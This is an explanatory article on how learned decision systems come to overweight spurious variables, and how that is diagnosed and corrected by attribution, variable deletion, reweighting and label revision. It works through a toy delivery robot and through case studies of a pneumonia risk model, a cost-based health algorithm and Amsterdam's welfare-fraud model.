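# Correcting a decision-making system that relies too much on one variable: diagnosis, data revision, retraining and verification

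## How a learned system comes to rely on the wrong variable

A machine-learning system learns its decision rule from examples instead of getting it from a programmer. Each example pairs pieces of information, called variables or features, with an answer, called the label. Training adjusts the system until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. This gives every variable some influence over the decision, but nothing in the procedure checks that the influence makes sense. A variable can match the label for reasons that hold only in the training examples. The system then overweights that variable, giving it more influence than its real connection to the right answer justifies.

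*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays successfully at some hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital very accurately, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone. The token is a shortcut, a variable that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops doing so once the system is in use.

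### How training sets the weights

An invented delivery robot makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The robot has to judge whether it is safe to cross a road, and it has two variables to go on. One is its own traffic sensor, which reads "safe" or "unsafe" and is right in 90% of the training cases. The other is whether pedestrians are crossing. People mostly cross when the road is clear and wait when it isn't, so this signal is right in 95% of the training cases. Safe and unsafe moments are equally common, and the two signals err independently. In 1,000 training cases the counts are:

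| | Pedestrians right | Pedestrians wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor right | 855 | 45 |
| Sensor wrong | 95 | 5 |

Each signal has the value +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. The robot multiplies each signal by a number, its weight, and adds the two products to get a score. It crosses if the score is positive and waits if it is negative. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability that crossing is safe.

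Training starts with both weights at zero, so every case gets a probability of 50%. The training program measures how far the probabilities are from the labels, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The first adjustment to each weight is proportional to how much more often its signal is right than wrong, which is 80 percentage points for the sensor and 90 for the pedestrians. The pedestrian weight is therefore larger from the first step onward.

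The nudging stops when each weight equals the logarithm of that signal's odds of being right. The sensor is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so its weight is ln 9 = 2.20. For pedestrians the odds are 19 to 1, so the weight is ln 19 = 2.94. These are the best possible weights for this data because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum.

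When the two signals conflict, the robot follows the one with the larger weight. Suppose pedestrians are crossing while the sensor reads "unsafe". The score is 2.94 − 2.20, or about +0.75, and the robot crosses with a stated confidence of 68%. This matches the table, where the signals conflict in 140 cases and the pedestrians are right in 95 of them (68%). Following the pedestrians is therefore the best available policy on the streets in the data, and nothing has gone wrong yet. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists among the usual reasons for shortcuts that models tend to settle on one when the variable that ought to matter is the noisier of the two.

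Suppose the robot now moves to a street where people cross whenever they like, so that their behaviour is right only half the time. The robot still follows them whenever they conflict with its sensor, so its accuracy falls to 50%, even though the sensor is right 90% of the time there. The correct weight for pedestrian behaviour on this street is ln 1 = 0, but the robot uses 2.94.

### Why accuracy on familiar data hides the error

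Developers usually test a system on a random part of the data that they kept out of training. The robot would score 95% on such a test, better than its sensor could manage alone, because the test cases come from the same streets as the training cases and the shortcut works on them too. A sensible developer would ship it after seeing that score. Collecting more data from those streets wouldn't help, because it would only produce a more precise estimate of the same 2.94.

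Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would classify these pictures correctly: use the shape, use the location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on similar pictures cannot reveal which rule it uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's performance dropped to random guessing, which showed that it had relied on location.

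The survey separates misleading correlations that exist in the world from those created by how someone gathered the data. People everywhere prefer to cross when the road is clear, so some of the pedestrian correlation is real. But a figure as high as 95% might reflect a developer recording only at crossings with traffic lights. In that case, the developer can fix the problem by recording elsewhere.

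A controlled experiment shows how large the hidden error can get. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) pasted photographs of cars onto backgrounds, put another object beside each car, and trained networks to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and the object each matched the label in 95% of the training images. Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy on images with the same mix of matches and mismatches as the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when only the background mismatched the label, 11.2 points lower when only the object did, and 69.2 points lower when both did. This last drop left accuracy at 28.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Images with both mismatches made up only one in 400 of the training set, so errors on them barely lowered the average accuracy.

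The robot's average accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy is zero in the 50 training cases where the pedestrians were wrong. For this reason, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is a system's accuracy on the subgroup of cases it handles worst.

### Tracing the error: inputs and training data

Fixing the robot involves tracing the bad decision to its source, revising the data, retraining on the revised data, and verifying the result on cases not used in the correction.

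Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, follow a similar cycle for medical systems. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that associates band-aids with harmless moles, because band-aids in the training photographs appeared mostly beside harmless ones. They reveal the bias, build a mathematical representation of it inside the network, revise the network, and evaluate it again. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) repeats the cycle until the search finds no more weaknesses, which is a fairly weak reason to stop because a poor search would also find none.

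Tracing involves two questions that are easy to confuse. Which input drove this decision? And which training data gave that input its influence? Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that separate research communities grew up around the two, though the mathematics is much the same. (They also cover attribution to a network's internal parts, such as single neurons.)

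Input attribution divides a single decision into contributions from each variable. For the robot, these contributions are the terms of the sum. In the conflict above, pedestrians contributed +2.94 and the sensor −2.20.

Most systems are not simple sums, and the usual tool for those is the Shapley value, from game theory. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes it as a way to share a payout (the prediction) fairly among players (the variables). The calculation starts with no variables known, so the score is at its average, which is zero for the robot. It then reveals the variables one at a time and records how far each moves the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. If the pedestrians come first, the score goes from 0 to 2.94, and adding the sensor brings it to 0.75. If the sensor comes first, the score goes from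 0 to −2.20, and adding the pedestrians brings it to 0.75. Each variable moves the score by the same amount in either order, so the Shapley values are again +2.94 and −2.20. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

The work of computing Shapley values exactly doubles with each extra variable, and thirty variables have over a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method for estimating these values, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that SHAP's general-purpose approximation assumes that the variables are independent and that the model is linear.

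The assumption of independence matters in the robot's case. Its two signals err independently, but they agree in 86% of cases because both track the same road. The calculation above treated an unknown sensor as equally likely to read either way. If the analyst instead fills in the readings that usually go with crossing pedestrians, and treats unknown pedestrians the same way, the values become +4.80 and −4.05, although the robot and the total of 0.75 are unchanged. Anyone who quotes a Shapley value should therefore state how they filled in the missing variables.

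A more direct test is the counterfactual one, which involves changing one variable, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the decision changes. In the same conflict, making only the pedestrians wait lowers the score to −5.14, and the robot stays put. Changing only the sensor, to "safe", raises the score to +5.14, but the robot was going to cross anyway. No change to the sensor ever alters this robot's decision, although input attribution assigns the sensor a sizable −2.20. Attribution measures how much an input contributes to the score, and an input can contribute a lot without ever changing the decision.

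Researchers can run the same test on a whole collection of cases. Li and colleagues noticed that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, had a Chinese watermark across the middle. They added a similar watermark to every test picture. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network became much more likely to predict "carton".

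It is hard to change a model's inputs and be certain that the right answer stays the same. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) describes a setting where this can be proved. Its model predicts which of two search programs will do better on a numerical problem. Both programs use only the ranking of candidate solutions, not the size of the differences between them. Tanaka and colleagues could therefore stretch and squeeze the values in the test problems, keeping their order, without changing the right prediction. The model's R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to variables that the stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 both times, so it would have looked much worse on the ordinary test alone.

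We still need to explain where the weight of 2.94 came from. Data attribution addresses this by estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain, and compare the results. This is far too slow for large networks. Zhang and colleagues describe faster substitutes, such as influence functions, which approximate the effect of removal without retraining.

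For the robot, simple counting is enough to measure each example's influence. The pedestrian weight is the logarithm of 950 cases where pedestrians were right over 50 where they were wrong. Removing one of the 950 lowers the weight by about 0.001, while removing one of the 50 raises it by about 0.02, nineteen times as much. No single example accounts for the weight, which comes from 950 correct and unremarkable cases. The problem comes from streets that nobody recorded, which data attribution cannot score because they aren't in the data. Attribution does show how few examples lower the weight, and that suggests a remedy.

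### Deleting the variable

The obvious fix is to remove the pedestrian variable and retrain. Using only the sensor, the robot would be right 90% of the time on any street where the sensor works as before.

Real systems rarely have only two variables. Suppose the robot also has a microphone that picks up footsteps on the road, and that the footsteps match the pedestrian variable in 98% of cases, whether or not the road is safe. The microphone is then a proxy for the pedestrian variable because it carries much of the same information. It is right when it matches a correct pedestrian variable or differs from a wrong one, which happens in 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 93.2%, of cases. Its weight after retraining is ln(0.932/0.068) = 2.62, still more than the sensor's 2.20, so the robot now follows the footsteps whenever the two conflict. The robot's accuracy on the old data falls from 95% to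 93.2%, and its accuracy on the new street is still 50%.

An audit before the deletion would not have caught this, because the microphone added no information while the pedestrian variable was present, so its weight was zero. The proxy gains influence only when the original variable is deleted. Even a less exact copy will outweigh the sensor if it matches the pedestrian variable in more than 94.4% of cases, because it is then right more often than the sensor.

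The same thing happens in trained networks. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) studied a network that predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour left the network more sensitive to earrings. Li and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their car images. One retraining method, which used labels for the background alone, reduced the accuracy drop caused by misleading backgrounds from 14.6 points to 4.2, but increased the drop caused by misleading objects from 11.3 points to 26.9.

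Deleting a variable can do harm even when no proxy replaces it and no information is lost. Khani and Liang show this with a small example. The true answer is 2a + 2b, and the training data is a single case with a = 1, b = 0 and the answer 2, which contains no information about b. Many weights fit this case, and training here picks the ones with the smallest sum of squares, which are 2 for a and 0 for b. Suppose the model is also given a spurious variable, s = a + αb, for some fixed number α. In the training case s equals 1, so a weight of 1 on a and 1 on s also gives the answer 2. The sum of squares is then 2 instead of 4, so training picks these weights. Because s contains αb, the model now gives b a weight of α without having seen any evidence about b.

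If α is near 2, this guess happens to be close, and deleting s makes the model worse. If α is −2, the guess is far off, and deletion helps. Which groups gain or lose therefore depends on what the training data left out. In Khani and Liang's experiments, removal lowered average accuracy, while the effect on particular groups ranged from a 30% increase to a 7% decrease. A developer who deletes a variable and checks only the average would miss nearly all of this variation.

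### Making the rare examples count more

The alternative is to keep the variable and change the data. In 50 of the 1,000 training cases, the pedestrians disagreed with the label. Counting each of those cases nineteen times brings their total to 950, equal to the number of remaining cases. The pedestrians are then right half the time, so their weight is ln 1 = 0. The sensor was right in 90% of both kinds of case, so its weight stays at 2.20. The retrained robot ignores the pedestrians and is right 90% of the time on both the old streets and the new one. The microphone's weight also falls to zero, because the footsteps it picks up match the pedestrians' behavior and are now right only half the time as well.

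This is reweighting. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the general statistical rule, which is to weight each kind of case by its frequency where the system will be used, divided by its frequency in the training data. On the new street, pedestrians are wrong in 50% of cases, against 5% in training, so those cases get a weight of 10. The others get 50/95, or about 0.53, so each case where pedestrians are wrong counts nineteen times as much as each of the others.

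Reweighting the cases makes the robot score 5 points lower on the old data, where the pedestrians really were the better guide. It also reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, to 1,900² / (950 + 50 × 361) = 190. The thousand cases now give about as steady an estimate as 190 equally weighted ones would. The five cases in which both signals were wrong together carry as much weight as 95 ordinary ones. Labelling mistakes are especially concerning because a case where somebody entered the wrong answer looks just like one where the pedestrians were wrong, so it also counts nineteen times.

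A factor of nineteen is also larger than the decisions require. The robot follows the sensor when the sensor and the pedestrians conflict as soon as the pedestrian weight falls below 2.20, and counting the 50 cases three times lowers that weight to ln(950/150) = 1.85. The robot then makes the same decisions as with the factor of nineteen, and the effective sample size is 864. Its confidence is still wrong, because on the new street it still treats crossing pedestrians as evidence. This matters only if something downstream uses the probability.

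The loss on familiar data is not always this large, because it depends on how well the remaining variables can predict the answer. The robot's sensor cannot do better than 90%, but a photograph shows the whole car, so a model can identify the car without the background or the other object. Li and colleagues' method trains on images in which they swapped backgrounds and objects between the two types of car. It cut the drop when both cues were misleading from 69.2 points to 5.9, and lost only 0.9 points on familiar images. Tanaka and colleagues saw a larger loss. Adding stretched problems to the training data improved results on stretched test problems, but lowered R² on the original ones by up to 0.31.

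Reweighting may have no effect on large networks. Byrd and Lipton trained a network on 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weighting changed how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, it no longer had a clear effect on the answers.

Weighting some training examples more heavily can have little effect on a big network, probably because the network can fit every example. Once it gets them all right, no mistakes remain to be weighted. For simple linear networks, earlier theory shows that the boundary between the classes settles where it is furthest from the nearest examples, a position that depends on where the examples lie and not on how heavily each one is weighted. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account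 of the effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small re-run of the experiments, came to the same conclusion.

The delivery robot avoids the problem only because it is so simple. Its data contains identical readings with both labels, so it cannot fit every case, and training has to trade errors on some cases against errors on others. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large weights inside the network restores some of the effect. The strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which developers normally choose for other reasons.

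So a developer cannot assume that a correction worked just because they entered the right numbers. They have to test the retrained system's decisions, and what they find depends on the test. On a random sample of old cases, the robot's accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%, and anybody who read only that figure would undo the repair. Worst-group accuracy on the same cases rises from zero to 90%. The counterfactual test also shows that the repair worked, since changing the pedestrians no longer changes any decision.

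However, changing the sensor reading now changes every decision, and neither result shows what happens when the sensor itself fails. Suppose heavy rain on the old streets cuts the sensor's accuracy to 60%. The original robot would still be right 95% of the time there because it follows the pedestrians, while the corrected one would be right 60% of the time.

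## Two hospital risk models: asthma and the cost of care

The delivery robot had two variables and a label that nobody could dispute, since a road is either safe to cross or it isn't. Hospital risk models have dozens of variables, and their labels are usually whatever the hospital recorded. In one American case from the 1990s, a model treated asthma as a sign that a pneumonia patient would survive. In another, reported in 2019, a model meant to find the sickest patients had learned to predict their medical bills. Changing how the first model used one variable fixed much of the problem, but no single variable was at fault in the second.

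### Asthma as good news

In the mid-1990s, a group of doctors and computer scientists centred on Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. They had records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record had 46 variables, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. The label was whether the patient died in hospital, and about 11% did. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

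One of the eight learned if-then rules, given as an example in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. A doctor can read a rule like this and object to it, which is how the asthma problem surfaced. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the program learned from one of the project's datasets that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

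The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. Asthma was therefore a shortcut that predicted survival only as long as doctors treated it as dangerous, and a hospital that followed the model would have stopped treating it that way.

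Ambrosino and colleagues don't print the asthma rule, but they describe the general problem. Their data covered only inpatients, so anyone who uses the model to send people home has to assume that patients who rarely die in hospital would rarely die at home either. They could not check this assumption with the test data. The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients whom the model labelled low risk. One version of the rules achieved this. It labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died. But all of them had received hospital care, so the 1% is their death rate with that care.

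### Why the team rejected the neural network

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On one dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, the standard statistical method, scored 0.77. Like the robot, logistic regression has one weight for each variable.

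The team chose logistic regression anyway. The rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, so the network almost certainly had too, but nobody could see it there. The network that Cooper and colleagues describe had about 600 weights, and no single weight gave the effect of asthma. Logistic regression also associated asthma with lower risk, but it did so through one negative coefficient, which the team could set to zero or make positive.

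The team could probably have repaired the network's treatment of asthma as well. Caruana and colleagues mention retraining without asthmatics, removing the asthma variable, and relabelling asthmatics as if they had died, to reflect how much care they needed. They admit that relabelling is crude because it confuses receiving care with dying. The team was more worried about errors that nobody had found. Their example is pregnancy. If hospitals also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might learn that pregnancy is protective and recommend sending them home, and nobody would know to look for the error.

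The accuracy lost through this caution depends on the dataset. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead in AUC was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues, who measured how many of the patients predicted to survive actually died, found all eight methods within one percentage point of each other. Giving up the network therefore sacrificed little accuracy there. The decision is harder to judge on the dataset with the gap of 0.09, where the network would presumably have caught some patients in real danger whom logistic regression would have missed. The team had no way to weigh those patients against the ones whom an undiscovered error might have harmed.

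### One curve for each variable

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a model that is nearly as easy to read as logistic regression. A generalized additive model also adds up one contribution per variable, but each contribution comes from a curve instead of a single weight:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

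Logistic regression forces every f to be a straight line. That is fine for asthma, which is only yes or no, but not for temperature, where both extremes are dangerous. The training program builds each curve out of small decision trees, each added to correct some of the error left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained the model on 100 random resamplings of the data and averaged the results, and a curve is less trustworthy where those results differ.

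The model adds up each variable's contribution to the log-odds of death. A death rate of 10% gives a baseline of −2.20, the logarithm of the odds, 1/9. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which gives −1.85, or a risk of 13.6%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises the risk to at least about 30%. Because the model consists of these contributions, readers can see them directly without using SHAP to estimate them.

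Some effects depend on two variables together. Cancer, for instance, adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. The fuller version of the model therefore includes 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of variables, each shown as a heat map instead of a curve. On the test patients, the version with only curves had an AUC of 0.854, and the version with pairs had 0.858. Logistic regression had 0.843, and the better of the two unreadable methods had 0.849. These differences are small, but at least on this dataset, using this readable model did not lower the AUC.

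As expected, asthma again wrongly lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since patients with these conditions may get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team, which included doctors, had not recognized the problem with chronic lung disease or chest pain.

Other odd shapes came from the record-keeping. The model did not distinguish between heart rates from 40 to 120, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database used a zero both for normal readings and for readings nobody had taken, and 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero.

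### Editing a curve by hand

The simplest repair is to set the asthma curve to zero. Training centres every curve to average zero across the patients, so removing one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall. An expert can also redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk. This is medically more accurate, but the data are little help in deciding how far to raise it, because most of the asthmatics in them received intensive care.

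In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues built an editing tool called GAM Changer and used it with a physician on the same pneumonia data. They set the effect of asthma to zero. They call this conservative, because asthmatics arguably have above-average risk, and leave any further adjustment to later experiments.

The group also edited the age curve. Predicted risk fell sharply after the age of 100, to about the level of somebody thirty years younger. This drop could be real, because people who live that long may be unusually robust, or it could be noise from a handful of patients. The physicians didn't want to deny care to centenarians on such thin evidence, so the group set their risk equal to that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the tool. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, because the model now wrongly predicted death for two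 patients who had survived. The tool also showed that the 28 were disproportionately women, which the overall accuracy figure would not have revealed.

The group suspected that treatment had also distorted another of their models, which predicted which children in a hospital needed treatment for sepsis. Its risk curve dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F. The physician guessed that doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, so the sepsis treatment came too late for the model to count it. The group flattened the dip because they preferred false alarms to missed cases of sepsis. They note that for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, they might have edited the model in the other direction.

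The accuracy figures cannot show whether such edits are right. The 5,000 pneumonia patients came from the training data, not a held-out sample. Even a held-out sample from the same hospitals would be misleading for asthma. Asthmatics there also went to intensive care, so a model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would score worse on them. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy on existing data as secondary to how an edited model performs in its intended use, so they planned to monitor the sepsis model in a large hospital.

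### What hand editing leaves in place

Deleting the pedestrian variable and retraining made the robot rely on its microphone instead. Hand editing avoids this, because if a developer sets the pedestrian weight to zero and changes nothing else, the microphone's weight also stays at zero and the robot follows its sensor. But the repair lasts only until somebody retrains the system. Retraining the hospital model on new records from the same hospitals would bring the asthma effect back.

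The pneumonia model is also a less clear-cut case than the robot, because training can spread one effect over several correlated variables. The records include wheezing and chronic lung disease. The curves for those variables may reflect some of the benefit of intensive care, and editing the asthma term doesn't correct them.

One such link is certain, because another of the 46 variables counts a patient's diseases, from 0 to 10, and asthma is one of the ten on Cooper and colleagues' list. A patient with only asthma has a count of one, which the model gives a higher risk than a count of zero. After the edit, that patient still gets a slightly higher predicted risk than an otherwise identical patient without asthma. This remaining effect is in the safe direction, but the editor would have to look at the curve for the disease count to know that.

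A more serious limit is that experts correct only what strikes them as wrong. Asthma stood out because every doctor knows it is dangerous. If the model gave a routine blood test a little too much influence, the curve would look ordinary. Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that high accuracy on test data does not make a model safe for patients, and that a human expert must be able to understand and edit it first. This seems right as a minimum requirement, but nobody on this project questioned the chest-pain effect for two decades.

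Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists their tool and a loan model that scored applicants with almost no debt lower than applicants with a little. Five thought this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of them raised the scores anyway, one because they thought a model shouldn't lower people's scores for having no debt. That may be good policy, but it doesn't correct a factual error. One participant worried that anyone with access could add whatever relationship they liked.

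### A score that predicted bills

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. In the health system under study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctors for a decision.

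Outside researchers rarely see more than a commercial algorithm's output, but Obermeyer and colleagues also had this one's inputs and the patients' actual health and costs, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, and the researchers compared it with how ill the patient turned out to be. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients with the same score.

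Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Black patients tended to receive lower scores. That is true only when comparing people who are equally ill. Across the whole sample, the figures were:

| Average per patient and year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
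| Active chronic conditions | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions, but their care cost only 12% more. An auditor who compared average scores would have found no problem, or even a slight bias in Black patients' favour.

The gap arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict cost. Health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most from extra care, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. The developers measured need by spending, which introduced the racial bias. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so an accurate prediction of Black patients' costs underestimates how ill they are.

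### Why leaving out race did not help

Race was not one of the algorithm's inputs, but leaving it out made no difference. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, but one gets $9,000 of care a year and the other, who has trouble reaching a clinic, gets $6,000. The difference appears in last year's claims and will probably appear in next year's, so a model that predicts cost well will give the second patient a lower score. If Black patients are more often in the second patient's position, they will get lower scores on average than other patients who are equally sick.

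Including race could even have widened the gap. A model that predicts cost from both illness and race would learn that care for Black patients costs less at the same level of illness, and would lower their scores.

The simple counterfactual test finds nothing here either, because changing a patient's recorded race cannot change a score that doesn't use it. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend a more demanding version. The analyst works out how the patient's other variables would have differed if the patient had been of another race, then recalculates the prediction. This version could reveal the cost algorithm's bias, because the hypothetical patient would have had different access to care and therefore different claims. But it requires a causal model of how race affects access and how access affects spending, and Kusner and Loftus point out that data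 alone generally cannot show which model is correct.

Readable curves would probably not have revealed the problem. They would have shown predicted cost rising with past spending and hospital stays, as an expert would expect. Every curve could be right for predicting cost even though the score was the wrong way to choose patients.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated who would qualify if the gap in illness disappeared. They took a White patient above the 97th percentile of risk score and a Black patient below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The size of this change depends on the measure of illness, which gives high blood pressure the same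 weight as kidney failure. But Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness than White patients with the same score, so the way conditions were counted does not fully explain the gap.

The 46.5% comes from swapping patients by hand, but a health system would need an algorithm that produces better scores. The researchers therefore tried label revision, training a model to predict a different outcome. HealthExec, a trade publication, reports that retraining the model to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

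According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the 84% reduction in bias refers to how far the new model reduced the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients compared with White patients at the same score. About 16% of the excess therefore remained. If the reduction were the same at every score, the gap of one condition at the 97th percentile would shrink to about 0.16. The figure doesn't mean that 84% of the overlooked patients got a place, or that the Black share of the programme reached 46.5%.

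The measure is also close to the new label. A model trained partly on patients' health should do well on a count of their illnesses, just as a model trained on costs does well on costs. A more independent check would use an outcome that was not part of the new label, such as later deaths.

The asthma error was partly a label error too. The pneumonia researchers' label recorded whether patients died with hospital care, but they needed to know whether the same patients would have died at home. With that label, asthma would presumably have raised the predicted risk without any editing. Hospital records can't show this for a patient who was in intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing people's care to collect better data is usually unethical. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check their model on a study that included outpatients, but doctors would have sent home mainly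 the patients who looked well enough, so probably few of them had asthma. Obermeyer and colleagues had an easier job because the diagnoses and test results they needed were already in the patients' health records.

A care-management programme exists to help the patients who will benefit most, so even a perfect measure of illness would not be quite the right label. A patient with six conditions that nurses can do little about may gain less from the programme than a patient with two that regular appointments would keep under control. To train a model on benefit, a health system would have to estimate how much the programme changes patients' health by comparing people in it with similar people outside it.

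## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: reweighting the training data

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) to flag welfare applications for investigation. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged too many migrants. The developers kept its variables and labels but reweighted the training examples, which had worked for the delivery robot. This worked in testing, but when the city used the corrected model on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones.

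Outsiders know a lot about this failure because the city released its documents and several versions of the model after a public records request. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents the resulting investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The calculations behind the investigation are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

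### What the model predicted

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening and send investigators fewer people overall, but more of the people whose applications contained real errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

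According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision, so a flag alone did not reject an application.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of readable additive model that exposed the asthma error. It used 15 variables, including past benefits, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnic group. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those that scored above 0.56.

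The labels came from 3,400 earlier investigations, each marked "investigation-worthy" or not. Bias could enter at two points. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the data excluded people they had never suspected. Investigators had then judged what they found, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The data were also unrepresentative, because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

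### Who the first version wrongly flagged

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

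The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before automating a decision. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

It seems odd that a model trained on the caseworkers' investigations should reverse their bias. Part of the answer is in the figures that Lighthouse Reports give for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
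|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those with nothing wrong | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion with nothing wrong, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The other 47% and 60% were labelled "investigation-worthy" in these data. A model trained on such cases will learn to flag characteristics that are more common among non-Dutch applicants, such as a particular housing history, even if it is never given their nationality.

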